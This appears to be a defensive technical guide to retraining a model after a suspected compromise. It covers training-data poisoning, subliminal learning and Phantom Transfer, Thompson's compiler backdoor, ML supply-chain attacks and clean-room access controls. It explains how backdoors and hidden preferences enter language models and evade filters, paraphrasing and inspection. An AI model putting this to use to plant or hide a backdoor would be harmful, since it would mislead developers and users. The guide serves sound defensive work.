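*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies the expired-domain attack, which it calls split-view poisoning, on datasets that list web addresses and captions for images. The attacker buys an expired domain on the list and puts a different image at the old address. A hash of the list does not detect the new image, because the list has not changed. One set of datasets came with hashes of the addresses and captions, but not of the images.

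At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset the researchers examined for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the image they had targeted in 60% of attempts. A similar attack, which also left the captions unchanged, aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as indecent and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts.

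Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned LAION-400M. Comparing copies of the dataset from different dates, they found that 183 million images, about 45% of the total, had changed since its release. They inspected a few thousand of the domains involved and found none that looked malicious. Websites resize images, replace them with adverts, or disappear. A team that discarded every web file with a changed hash could therefore lose almost half its data without removing any poison.

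Changed content on a domain that also has a new owner is a better warning sign. In a smaller dataset of about three million images, the researchers compared images by appearance and found only one such domain hosting more than ten images, so people could check the results by hand. A speculator had bought the domain to show adverts.

If the fresh download matches the stored copy, an intruder probably did not alter the file in the developer's storage. Both copies could still be poisoned, since an attacker who owned the domain at the first download may still own it. The team should keep new downloads separate from the stored copy, because a page fetched again can contain poisoned content that the original did not.

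Wikipedia needs a different check, because most developers use periodic snapshots of it. Carlini and colleagues found that the English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied. Volunteers might undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot would still contain it. The researchers call this frontrunning. They suggest that snapshot makers wait before including new edits and apply corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. A team retraining months later can make these corrections itself, because each article's public history shows which edits in the snapshot were soon removed by volunteers.

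### Replaying the filters and checking the labels

A training set has usually passed through many steps since it was downloaded, and an intruder could have tampered with any of them. The audit may have compared the stored dataset with the output of a fresh run of the filters. For retraining, the team can go further by discarding the processed files and rebuilding them from raw data with the reviewed code. This removes any change an intruder made only to a processed file.

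Rebuilding the dataset requires a log of every transformation, in order, with the code version and settings for each. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping one, and the NSA advises storing each lasting change to a data item as a new entry so that the original survives. If the log has a gap, the team has to rewrite the missing step and accept that the new dataset will differ from the old one.

The team should test the filters before relying on them. Banerjee and Aarne propose doing this with canaries, known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. If the canaries get through, someone may have weakened the filter. The team should run the test on a separate copy of the data so that a missed canary does not end up in the new model's training data.

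Code can't regenerate human labels, so new people have to relabel a sample without seeing the old answers. Each labeller's account should have its own sample. Suppose one labeller gave 5,000 labels and deliberately falsified 1% of them. A random sample of 300 of that labeller's items has a 95% chance of including at least one false label (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the 300 items came from the combined work of a hundred labellers who each gave 5,000 labels, probably only about three would be from the dishonest one.

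Honest raters also disagree, so one mismatch proves little. An account whose mismatches all favour the same answer or all involve the same phrase deserves a closer look. Relabelling will not find clean-label poison. It also gives no independent evidence if the new raters rely on suggestions from the suspect model.

### What a random sample can find

These steps provide a good deal of information about the data's bytes and origin but little about its content. Reading a random sample is the simplest content check, but it is very weak for a large corpus.

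Take one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, the number that was enough in the 250-document experiment. The chance that a random sample of one million includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/10⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents among a billion, a random sample has to contain about 12 million documents (ln 20 × 10⁹/250). Reading them at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. This assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they see. If they recognise half, the required sample doubles.

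If reviewers read *n* random documents and find no poisoned ones, they can say with 95% confidence that the poisoned share is below about 3/*n*. A corpus of one billion documents could still contain up to about 3,000 poisoned documents after a clean sample of one million, 12 times as many as were needed in the experiment.

Sampling works much better on a small source where the poison is concentrated. If 180 of a website's roughly 40,000 documents are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 99% chance of including at least one. So it makes sense to divide reviewers' time among the sources that outsiders could most easily have written to.

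### What a filter can stop

An automated filter can check every document. If it catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, one in a thousand gets through, so an attacker who needs 250 in the training set has to plant about 250,000.

Banerjee and Aarne do the same calculation in tokens. They assume 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in all, so the attacker would need 287 million tokens to get enough past the 99.9% filter. That is 0.00029% of the training text for their hypothetical model, which has 5 trillion parameters and is trained on 100 trillion tokens. With a 99% filter, 29 million tokens would be enough. The poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues were somewhat longer, totaling about 420,000 tokens, which would raise the requirement under the 99.9% filter to 420 million.

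The two calculations give the same result for the filter but different impressions of the attacker's task. 250,000 documents are 0.025% of one billion, which is noticeable if they resemble each other, but the same amount of text looks negligible as a share of 100 trillion tokens. The absolute number is a better guide to the attacker's task, because someone has to publish 250,000 documents and get crawlers to collect them, which is far more work than publishing 250 and leaves more traces.

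Both calculations assume that the filter has the same chance of catching each poisoned document, independently of the others. A capable attacker would test documents against similar filters and plant only the kinds that pass. If the filter catches 6% of a particular kind, the attacker needs about 266 documents instead of 250,000. A detection rate measured on known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter will catch a new one. Banerjee and Aarne argue for keeping filter details secret so that attackers cannot practise against them.

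### Selecting a clean subset

A team could try to find some data that is certainly clean instead of finding all the poisoned data. Many defences need a small trusted set to start from. For example, the method by Alex and colleagues compares every training image with 250 images known to be clean.

In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that five defences of this kind deteriorated sharply when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. Neither human inspection nor existing automated tools selected clean examples precisely enough, and many of the results were worse than random selection.

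Their own method relies on the way poisoning changes the relationship between inputs and labels. A model trained only on clean examples should predict the poisoned ones badly, because nothing in the clean data supports what they teach. The program therefore searches for a subset *S* of the data *D* that makes the following loss as large as possible:

*L*(model trained on *S*, tested on the rest of *D*)

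Testing every possible subset would be impossible, so the program gives each example an adjustable weight and improves the weights step by step. In the team's experiments, the selected subsets contained no poisoned examples under a wide range of attacks and were large enough for the existing defences to work.

Those experiments used image classifiers, and the method selects a reference set, not a whole training corpus. It also depends on the poisoned data differing from the clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every general detection method must make an assumption of this kind.

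Without some assumption about what natural data looks like, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from an ordinary feature of the data. For example, in a set of product reviews, every review that mentions a certain brand might be positive, either because the brand is good or because its owner planted the reviews. If the text would be identical in both cases, any program that examines only the text has to give the same answer in both, so it will either miss the attack or flag an honest pattern.

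Detection can still work. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a detector that assumes the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and they report that it works well when this is true. A team using any such tool should write down its assumptions and consider whether this attacker's data would fit them. A few hundred plausible code samples might not stand out in a corpus, although the 250 gibberish documents probably would.

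The argument also makes records of where data came from more valuable. In the review example, discovering that one office wrote all the reviews could settle the question when reading them cannot.

### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. This text can affect a model in ways that reading it does not reveal.

Cloud, Le and colleagues named the effect subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the basic experiment as follows:

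1. An instruction tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program deletes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often ends up naming cats far more than it did before. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites other work in which backdoors, the more serious concern after a compromise, passed from teacher to student in a similar way.

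Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument needs one training step. Let *w* be the student's starting weights and *w* + δ the teacher's, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by approximately *J*δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

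Δ*w* = η · *J*ᵀ*J*δ

and the overlap between that move and the teacher's change is

⟨Δ*w*, δ⟩ = η · ‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the prompt was about. A student trained to copy the teacher on lists of numbers moves towards the teacher's weights and can acquire the trait too. The argument does not apply if the student starts from unrelated weights, because the gap between the two models is then no longer a small δ.

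If this account is right, a developer only has to worry about closely related models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how close the relationship has to be. They used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students, in percentage points over the matched control.

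| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect was much weaker between unrelated models, though a few students still gained a great deal. When both starting weights and data order differed, the largest gain was 61.1 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often needed long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so ordinary training might produce smaller gains.

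Other experiments give conflicting results on how far the effect extends. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction for any of the three animals tested. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile even between copies of one model. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but only in a 160-million-parameter model, and it is still unclear what happens in large models.

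Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could depend on the surrounding text. One student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction named wolves 50.4% of the time when that instruction was present and 12.9% when it was absent. A test with different instructions could therefore miss a trait that the training data had passed on.

Inspecting the data is unlikely to reveal a signal passed from teacher to student. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, describe this signal as invisible to human inspection and argue that it comes largely from meaningless quirks in the teacher's weights. When they added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, the transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another, as this explanation predicts. They found a trace of the signal in the gradients that the number lists produced,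 but only when they had biased the teacher by adding a fixed vector to its internal state. They found it by comparing the gradients with that vector, which an investigator would not have.

### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning through number lists is mostly of laboratory interest, because few developers fine-tune on random numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) adapted the idea to ordinary instruction data (requests and answers).

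Researchers took the prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples, and told a teacher model to answer briefly while feeling warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that hinted at the target. They used about 100 search patterns per target to catch words such as "Parliament". A language model that had been told about the attack then scored each remaining answer three times, and the researchers removed any answer that scored above zero even once. Typical remaining answers included a temperature conversion and a short definition of an API.

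The researchers fine-tuned other models on what was left and asked each one 50 versions of a question about a favourite, such as its favourite person or country. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target, while models trained on the poisoned answers often did. The effect also occurred across model families. Training on answers from Google's Gemma 3 changed how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 responded, and in a later test a Qwen model named Reagan in 96% of its answers.

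Draganov and colleagues then applied further defences to the data before training. For GPT-4.1 trained on Gemma's answers, the share of answers naming the target was as follows:

| Target | After removing a random 10% | After filtering by an informed model | After paraphrasing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
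| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed model was told the target, the method and the teacher, yet it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The word-frequency filter did no better, flagging 4 to 5%, roughly the rate at which it was set to flag clean text. The same types of filter caught every example of a conventional backdoor with an unusual trigger word, so poor filters alone don't explain the low rates. Paraphrasing had more effect, especially when the target was Stalin, but did not reliably remove the attack.

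Attackers could also add a trigger. The researchers made a dataset of 50,000 examples and poisoned half of them by pairing faintly pro-Reagan requests with faintly pro-Catholic answers. The resulting models mentioned Catholicism more often when the user mentioned Reagan. Filtering and paraphrasing failed against this version too.

Phantom Transfer has limits that matter for a retraining. Unless stated otherwise, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in the 250-document experiment. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Open-ended requests carried the preference much better than narrow ones. The experiments cover fine-tuning, short answers and preferences for public figures, countries and religions, so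 they do not show that the same method could plant insecure code or survive in a pretraining corpus. The researchers also did not formally test whether human readers would notice the poisoning.

### Which model-written data to exclude

The suspect model's output should stay out of the new training set even when every line looks harmless. The team cannot inspect the output for a backdoor it has not identified, and the subliminal learning results suggest that inspection could fail even for a known backdoor. The exclusion should cover synthetic examples, chat logs, summaries and paraphrases. It should also cover ratings and filtering decisions, because a model that chooses which examples to keep can influence the new model without writing any of them.

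Relatives of the suspect model need the same treatment. Models fine-tuned from it may have inherited the backdoor, and models that share its pretrained base may have learned from the same poisoned data. The experiments suggest that a new model starting from that base would pick up their traits most easily. A relative whose training finished before the last trusted point is safer, if independent records confirm the date.

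A model retrained from scratch can still share its starting weights with the old one. Training programs generate these random weights from a number called a seed, so reusing the old seed with the same design would produce the same weights. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, shared starting weights raised the median gain from 0.8 to 6.0 points when the data order differed. Choosing a new seed is therefore a simple precaution in case some of the suspect model's output gets into the new training data. This is inferred from small models, and nobody appears to have tested it in a real retraining.

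In distillation, the student usually learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token, which contains more information than the text alone. Tang and colleagues tested a version where the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and transfer did not consistently work better between related models. The training text contained nothing a filter could detect, so the team should not use the suspect model or its relatives to supply probabilities for distillation either.

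Text from other developers' models is a harder case. Banerjee and Aarne treat a developer's own model as the main danger because they understood subliminal learning to work only between models with the same base. The results from Tang and colleagues and from Draganov and colleagues weaken that assumption. A developer probably can't exclude all model-written text from a recent web crawl, but a fine-tuning set is small enough to control. The developer could use human-written answers there or limit the share from any one outside model. Such a limit should weaken an attack like Phantom Transfer, which depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, but it would not stop a conventional backdoor that needs only 250 examples.

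All these rules require a record of which model wrote each example, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping one. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, warns that an attacker with access to an unfinished model could use it to craft harmless-looking examples that push the model's weights in a chosen direction. The note suggests admitting data generated partway through training only if someone has tracked and vetted its origin.

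For web text, the team can use the suspect model's release date as a cut-off. Pages collected before that date cannot contain text that public users generated with the model, though they may contain text from earlier related models.

### What discarding data costs

Every exclusion makes the dataset smaller. A rough estimate of the cost comes from a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

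*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the average loss per token, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, it gives these results:

| Share of data discarded | Predicted loss | Predicted perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 2.11 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 2.34 | 10.3 |

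On this estimate, dropping a tenth of the corpus barely affects the model's performance, but dropping nine-tenths reduces it substantially. The exact numbers would differ for another model and dataset, but they suggest that a team can exclude a doubtful source with little loss if it is a small part of the corpus.

The formula assumes that the discarded data resembles the rest, which is rarely true. If the untraceable files hold most of the corpus's Swahili or most of its medical text, the average loss may hardly change while the model becomes much worse at that language or subject. Carlini and colleagues cite a related warning from Birhane and colleagues that careless filtering can erase the experiences of marginalised groups. False alarms have the same effect. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of clean text removes ten million documents from a corpus of one billion, and these may be the unusual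 ones whose loss would harm the model most.

Repeating the remaining data can make up for some of the loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as new text. But repetition also exposes the model more often to any poison that the checks missed. Snapshots from before the last trusted point and newly licensed texts avoid that drawback, though both need the same checks.

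Before settling on a dataset, the team can train two small models, one with a doubtful source and one without it, and compare them on the tasks that matter. If the difference is negligible, the source can stay in quarantine. If the model trained without the source lacks a needed skill, the source's files are worth the effort of tracing, relabelling and reading.

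## Building the clean room and controlling access

Verified data can still produce a backdoored model if someone has tampered with the script that loads the data, or if the intruder can still log in. The clean room should prevent both, but the developer has to build it with tools and staff from an environment they no longer trust. No public guidance appears to describe the construction step by step. The order below is therefore inferred from how security teams rebuild compromised networks, although published evidence supports several of its parts.

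### What to replace and what to reuse

| Step | New or reused | Check before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accounts and keys | New, created on a newly bought computer | Every old password, token and key fails |
| 2. Log server | New, run by people outside the training team | A test event appears, and the person who caused it cannot delete it |
| 3. Network | New, with no route to the old network or the internet | Attempts to connect out from inside fail |
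| 4. Machines and firmware | Hardware reusable after wiping and reinstalling firmware | Firmware hashes match the manufacturer's |
| 5. Operating images and compilers | New, from the supplier's signed files | Two people who build the image separately get the same hash |
| 6. Libraries | New copies of fixed versions, rebuilt where possible | Hashes match an approved list |
| 7. Training code | The last reviewed version | The commit identifier matches an independent record |
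| 8. Evaluation tools | Reviewed code, with some new tests | The tools give the expected scores on a model with known results |
| 9. Data | Verified data only | The Merkle root matches the manifest |

The log server comes early so that it can record the rest of the construction.

Firmware is software stored on a machine's own chips, and it survives wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system. A server has firmware in its motherboard, network cards, disks and GPUs, and usually in a small management controller that lets administrators operate the machine remotely, even when it is switched off. If the audit shows that the intruder had administrator rights on the old machines, using different machines is safer than trying to clean them. Customers who rent cloud machines usually can't inspect the firmware, so they depend on the provider for step 4. They can still open a new cloud account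 under different administrators, which leaves all the old permissions behind.

Evaluation tools need new tests because an intruder who copied the old ones could have designed a backdoor to evade them. The tools should also run on separate machines that can read the weights but not change them.

Before importing the real data, the team can train a tiny model as a rehearsal while someone from outside the team tries to break the rules. That person might add an unapproved file, log in with an expired credential or delete a log entry. If any of these attempts succeeds, the room isn't ready for the real data.

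### Thompson's compiler

Step 5 is harder than it looks. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a binary that a machine can run, and developers usually build a new compiler with an older one. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how an attacker can use this dependence to hide a backdoor that no reader of the source code will find.

1. Thompson added a few lines to the source of the C compiler. Whenever the compiler processed the login program of the Unix operating system, these lines inserted a second password that he knew.
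2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed them. So he added more lines, which detected when the compiler was compiling its own source and inserted both sets of lines into the result.
3. He compiled this altered source once and installed the binary as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both sets of lines from the source.

The source of the compiler and the login program was now clean, but every compiler built with the installed binary contained the backdoor.

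Thompson explained the principle with a harmless example. In C, \v stands for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. Programmers who add support for \v to a compiler must first write the number 11 in its source. After compiling and installing that version, they can replace the number with \v, because the installed binary already translates it. From then on, the number exists only in the binary and is carried into each new version compiled with it.

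*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used the altered compiler against another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The compiler never left the company. Karger and Schell had already described a similar trapdoor in their security review of the Multics operating system.

The compilers on the old build machines should stay out of the clean room, because recompiling reviewed code with them could reintroduce a backdoor. Thompson concluded more broadly that you can't trust code "that you did not totally create yourself", but nobody could build a clean room on that rule, because it would mean writing the compiler, the operating system and the code inside the processor.

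### Reproducible builds and double-compiling

A build is reproducible if the same source always gives exactly the same binary. Two people can then compile the source on separately managed machines and compare hashes. If the hashes match, an intruder would have had to tamper with both machines in the same way to alter the binary. But if both people use copies of the same malicious compiler, the hashes will match and both binaries will have the same backdoor.

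Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, adds a second, unrelated compiler. Wheeler credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who posted it in 1998. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's binary, *s* its published source code, and *T* a trusted compiler from elsewhere. Let *c*(*s*, *X*) be the binary produced by compiling *s* with *X*.

1. Check that *A* can reproduce itself, so that *c*(*s*, *A*) = *A*. If it can't, the later comparison is unlikely to be informative.
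2. Compile the source with the trusted compiler to get *B* = *c*(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile the same source again with the result to get *C* = *c*(*s*, *B*).
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

*A* and *B* normally contain different bytes, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if *A* has not been tampered with, both are faithful translations of *s* and should produce the same output from the same input, so *C* = *c*(*s*, *B*) = *c*(*s*, *A*) = *A*. If *A* contains a backdoor like Thompson's, *T* does not insert it into *B*, so *C* lacks it too and does not match *A*. *T* may be slow or even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this result.

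A match shows that *s* accurately describes *A*. People still have to read *s*, because a backdoor written openly in the source would also produce a match. The method also requires the compiler's source code, and much of the software that translates programs for GPUs is proprietary. For that software, a developer usually has to accept the manufacturer's signed copy.

Reproducible builds can work at a large scale. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from the 2017–2023 history of a collection for Nix. Nix is a package manager (a program that installs software) that specifies the inputs to each build in unusual detail. More than 99% of the packages could be rebuilt, and between 69% and 91% came out identical, with the share rising over time.

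Results are much worse for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that distributes many machine-learning libraries. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026) ran two automated rebuilding tools on 10,449 popular releases. The tools produced a package for 68.0% and 56.5% of them, respectively. Only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds matched the published files byte for byte. Among rebuilds that used the same source as the original, 60.2% and 78.9% matched under a comparison program that ignores explainable differences.

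Dietrich and colleagues also excluded 1,731 releases with compiled components, because these are harder to reproduce. Core model-training libraries often have such components, so a developer who rebuilds them should expect many harmless mismatches with the public copies. It is more useful to compare two builds made inside the clean room on machines run by different people. If they match, the team can install its own build instead of the public file.

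Rebuilding need not take long. The study's rebuilds took about 24 days on one 12-core computer, or just over three minutes per release for both tools combined. At that rate, 300 libraries would take about 17 hours, although large compiled libraries would take longer and need more human attention.

### Two poisoned libraries

Attackers have altered libraries that AI developers use. In December 2024, they compromised Ultralytics, a widely used computer vision package, and added a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of malicious releases. In the first round, the attackers poisoned a build cache, a store of files that an automated build reuses to save time. The project's normal release process then packaged the malicious code, so reviewing the project's source would not have revealed it. In the second round, they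 used an old PyPI access token that nobody had revoked.

In March 2026, attackers put password-stealing code into LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its builds. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the build requested Trivy without specifying a version, so it ran a compromised copy that stole the token LiteLLM used to publish releases.

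According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The package normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 in that time. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations were fetching the latest version.

Pinning prevents that by naming the exact version of each library and the hash of its file, so that the installer rejects anything else. PyPI warns that version numbers alone are not enough, and the common command "pip freeze" records versions but no hashes. The list also has to cover all of the libraries' dependencies and the tools that run during the build, as the Trivy case shows.

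PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that refuses any release less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the LiteLLM attack, because PyPI withdrew the malicious versions within hours. But a cooldown works only if somebody else notices the problem before it ends. People can detect code that steals passwords because it connects to an outside server, but code that changes a few training examples might go unnoticed for months. For a clean room, it makes sense to choose versions from before the last trusted point and review what has changed since the last version the team examined. Older versions may have known security flaws, but these are harder for outsiders to exploit on a network with no internet connection.

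### What provenance and signatures prove

Build provenance is a signed statement of what produced a file, including the source code, build system and settings. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public standard that grades this evidence. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the statement. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing keys.

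In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a set of web-programming libraries, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers submitted a proposed change that ran automatically with the project's own permissions, and used it to poison a shared build cache. The real release process later loaded the cache, and the malicious code then read a temporary publishing token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

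The packages carried valid provenance that correctly named TanStack's repository, build service and release process, so a check for the expected builder would have passed. SLSA says that a Level 3 service would have prevented the cache poisoning, but some reports wrongly credited the packages with Level 3 provenance. The developer should therefore check which level a build service meets before relying on its provenance statements.

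Even Level 3 provenance shows only that the service faithfully turned some source code into a package, not that the source was harmless. In a clean room, provenance is useful mainly for confirming that an image or library came from the approved source through the approved build. The team also has to build without caches from the old environment.

Model signing applies the same idea to weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry body behind SLSA, has a tool that creates a signed manifest of a model's files, which anyone who downloads the model can check. This protects against an attacker who swaps the weights after signing, but not against a backdoor added during training, because the signature on the backdoored weights will still be valid.

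The signing key needs protection too. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware reached two employees' computers and stole a limited amount of credential material from code repositories they could access. Those repositories contained certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. The company found no sign of misuse but replaced the certificates as a precaution. A clean room's signing key is safer in a dedicated hardware device that signs files without releasing the key.

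OpenAI had already begun rolling out settings that would have blocked the download, but those two computers did not have them yet. In a clean room, such protections have to be working on every machine before training starts.

### Controls against theft and controls against tampering

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the best-known framework for protecting a model from intruders. Banerjee and Aarne describe it as a threat model and defensive framework for keeping weights secret, and say that nothing equivalent maps the threats, sets security levels or gives concrete guidance for protecting a model's integrity. A developer can still use RAND's work to decide how strong an attacker the clean room should withstand, because many of the same controls keep out both thieves and saboteurs.

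Some controls against theft do little against tampering. A limit on outgoing traffic could slow or reveal the theft of a model's weights, because the files are large. The weights of the 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document experiment fill about 26 gigabytes. The same limit would not catch the experiment's 250 poisoned documents, which travel inwards and total less than 2 megabytes at about four bytes per token. The clean room therefore needs to check everything that enters, however small.

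### Roles and monitored access

Each person's role should give them only the permissions they need, and nobody should be able to both propose a change and approve it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise any change to a dataset or data filter. One way to divide the work is as follows:

| Role | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Propose data and check it outside the room | Write to training storage |
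| Training engineer | Start and stop approved jobs | Change code or data without approval |
| Approver | Approve other people's requests | Approve their own requests |
| Import operator | Bring in files that two approvers have signed for | Choose the files |
| Log keeper, outside the training team | Read all logs and stop the run | Change code, data or weights |

The remaining controls are common in ordinary high-security computing, and applying them to a retraining is an inference.

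Staff receive a credential when they start an approved task, and it expires soon afterwards, perhaps within an hour. Expiry would have prevented the second round of the Ultralytics attack, which used a forgotten token, but it would not have stopped the TanStack attackers, who used a short-lived token as soon as they had stolen it. Each credential should therefore also allow only one kind of action on named files.

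Data can enter the clean room through a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. Malicious code that gets in can't use that link to send passwords out, as the LiteLLM malware did, or to request further instructions. The diode does not make the incoming data safe. Logs can leave through a separate one-way link, and the finished weights should leave only after two people approve their release.

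Staff log in through a single gateway that records every command and its output. A command such as "run prepare.py" doesn't show what the script contains, so the gateway should also save the script and its hash. The recordings may contain passwords or private data, so only the log keeper and a few auditors should be able to open them.

**Independent logs.** The log keeper's server accepts new entries but doesn't let the training team edit old ones. An outside firm can also have access to the logs. After the TanStack attack reached its code repositories, the software company Grafana Labs hired the security firm Mandiant for an independent audit and gave it access to the company's log environment, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

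**Review during the run.** Each day, the log keeper matches every session and change to an approved request, and anything without a match needs an explanation that day. Some alerts can be automatic. SLSA points out that both TanStack builds that published malicious packages had failed, so an alert for publications from failed builds could have caught them within minutes. A clean room could have a similar alert for failed training jobs that save a new checkpoint.

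### One request to add a dataset

In an invented example, a team has quarantined a dataset that nobody could trace, and the team's small test model now does badly on medical questions in Swahili. A data engineer finds a replacement, an archive of 12,000 health leaflets published by a government ministry.

1. **Monday, 10:05.** The engineer files a request with the source address, download date, archive hash and reason. The request reports the evidence for unchanged bytes, known origin and harmless content separately, and notes that the ministry does not sign its files.
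2. **Monday, 15:30.** An approver who did not prepare the data downloads the archive again from another network and gets the same hash. With a Swahili speaker, the approver reads 300 leaflets chosen at random and finds nothing suspicious. At 95% confidence, this puts the poisoned share below about 1%, or 120 leaflets.
3. **Tuesday, 11:20.** An approver from the security team checks that the web domain has not recently changed hands. Both approvers then sign the archive's hash. If someone later substitutes another file with the same name, the signatures will not match it.
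4. **Tuesday, 14:00.** The import operator receives a credential that allows writing to one folder for 30 minutes, and sends the archive through the diode. The storage system recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one and saves the file to write-once storage.
5. **Tuesday, 14:12.** The system adds the archive to the manifest and sends the new Merkle root to an outside auditor. The log server records the following entry.

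| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 0147, add Swahili health leaflets |
| Proposed by | Data engineer 3 |
| Approved by | Data approver 1, security approver 2 |
| Imported by | Import operator 1, session recording 0892 |
| File | 12,000 documents, with the SHA-256 hash of the archive |
| Manifest | Version 31 replaced by version 32, with both Merkle roots |
| Known gaps | Publisher's signature missing; 300 documents read |

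If the ministry had updated the archive between Monday morning and the second download, the hashes would have differed, and the engineer would have had to find out why and file a new request. That is annoying when the ministry has just corrected a spelling mistake, but an approval should not carry over to a file that nobody has checked.

If the new model later misbehaves in Swahili, investigators can use the log entry to find out within minutes who added the data, what they checked and what they left unchecked. The entry does not prove that the leaflets are harmless.

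### Insiders and senior staff

An insider can do harm with permissions the company deliberately gave them, as the ByteDance intern allegedly did. Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely and attacks by governments more likely, but the two overlap, since intelligence services recruit employees.

A rough calculation shows why requiring approval by two people helps. Suppose 20 people have access and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to sabotage the training. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If an attack needs two willing people, the chance falls to about 1.7%. Reducing the access list to eight people lowers it to about 0.3%. The 1% is invented, and people aren't independent when one of them manages another or the same outsider recruits both. Two-person approval also fails if approvers sign without reading the requests, which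 becomes more likely when they receive dozens each day.

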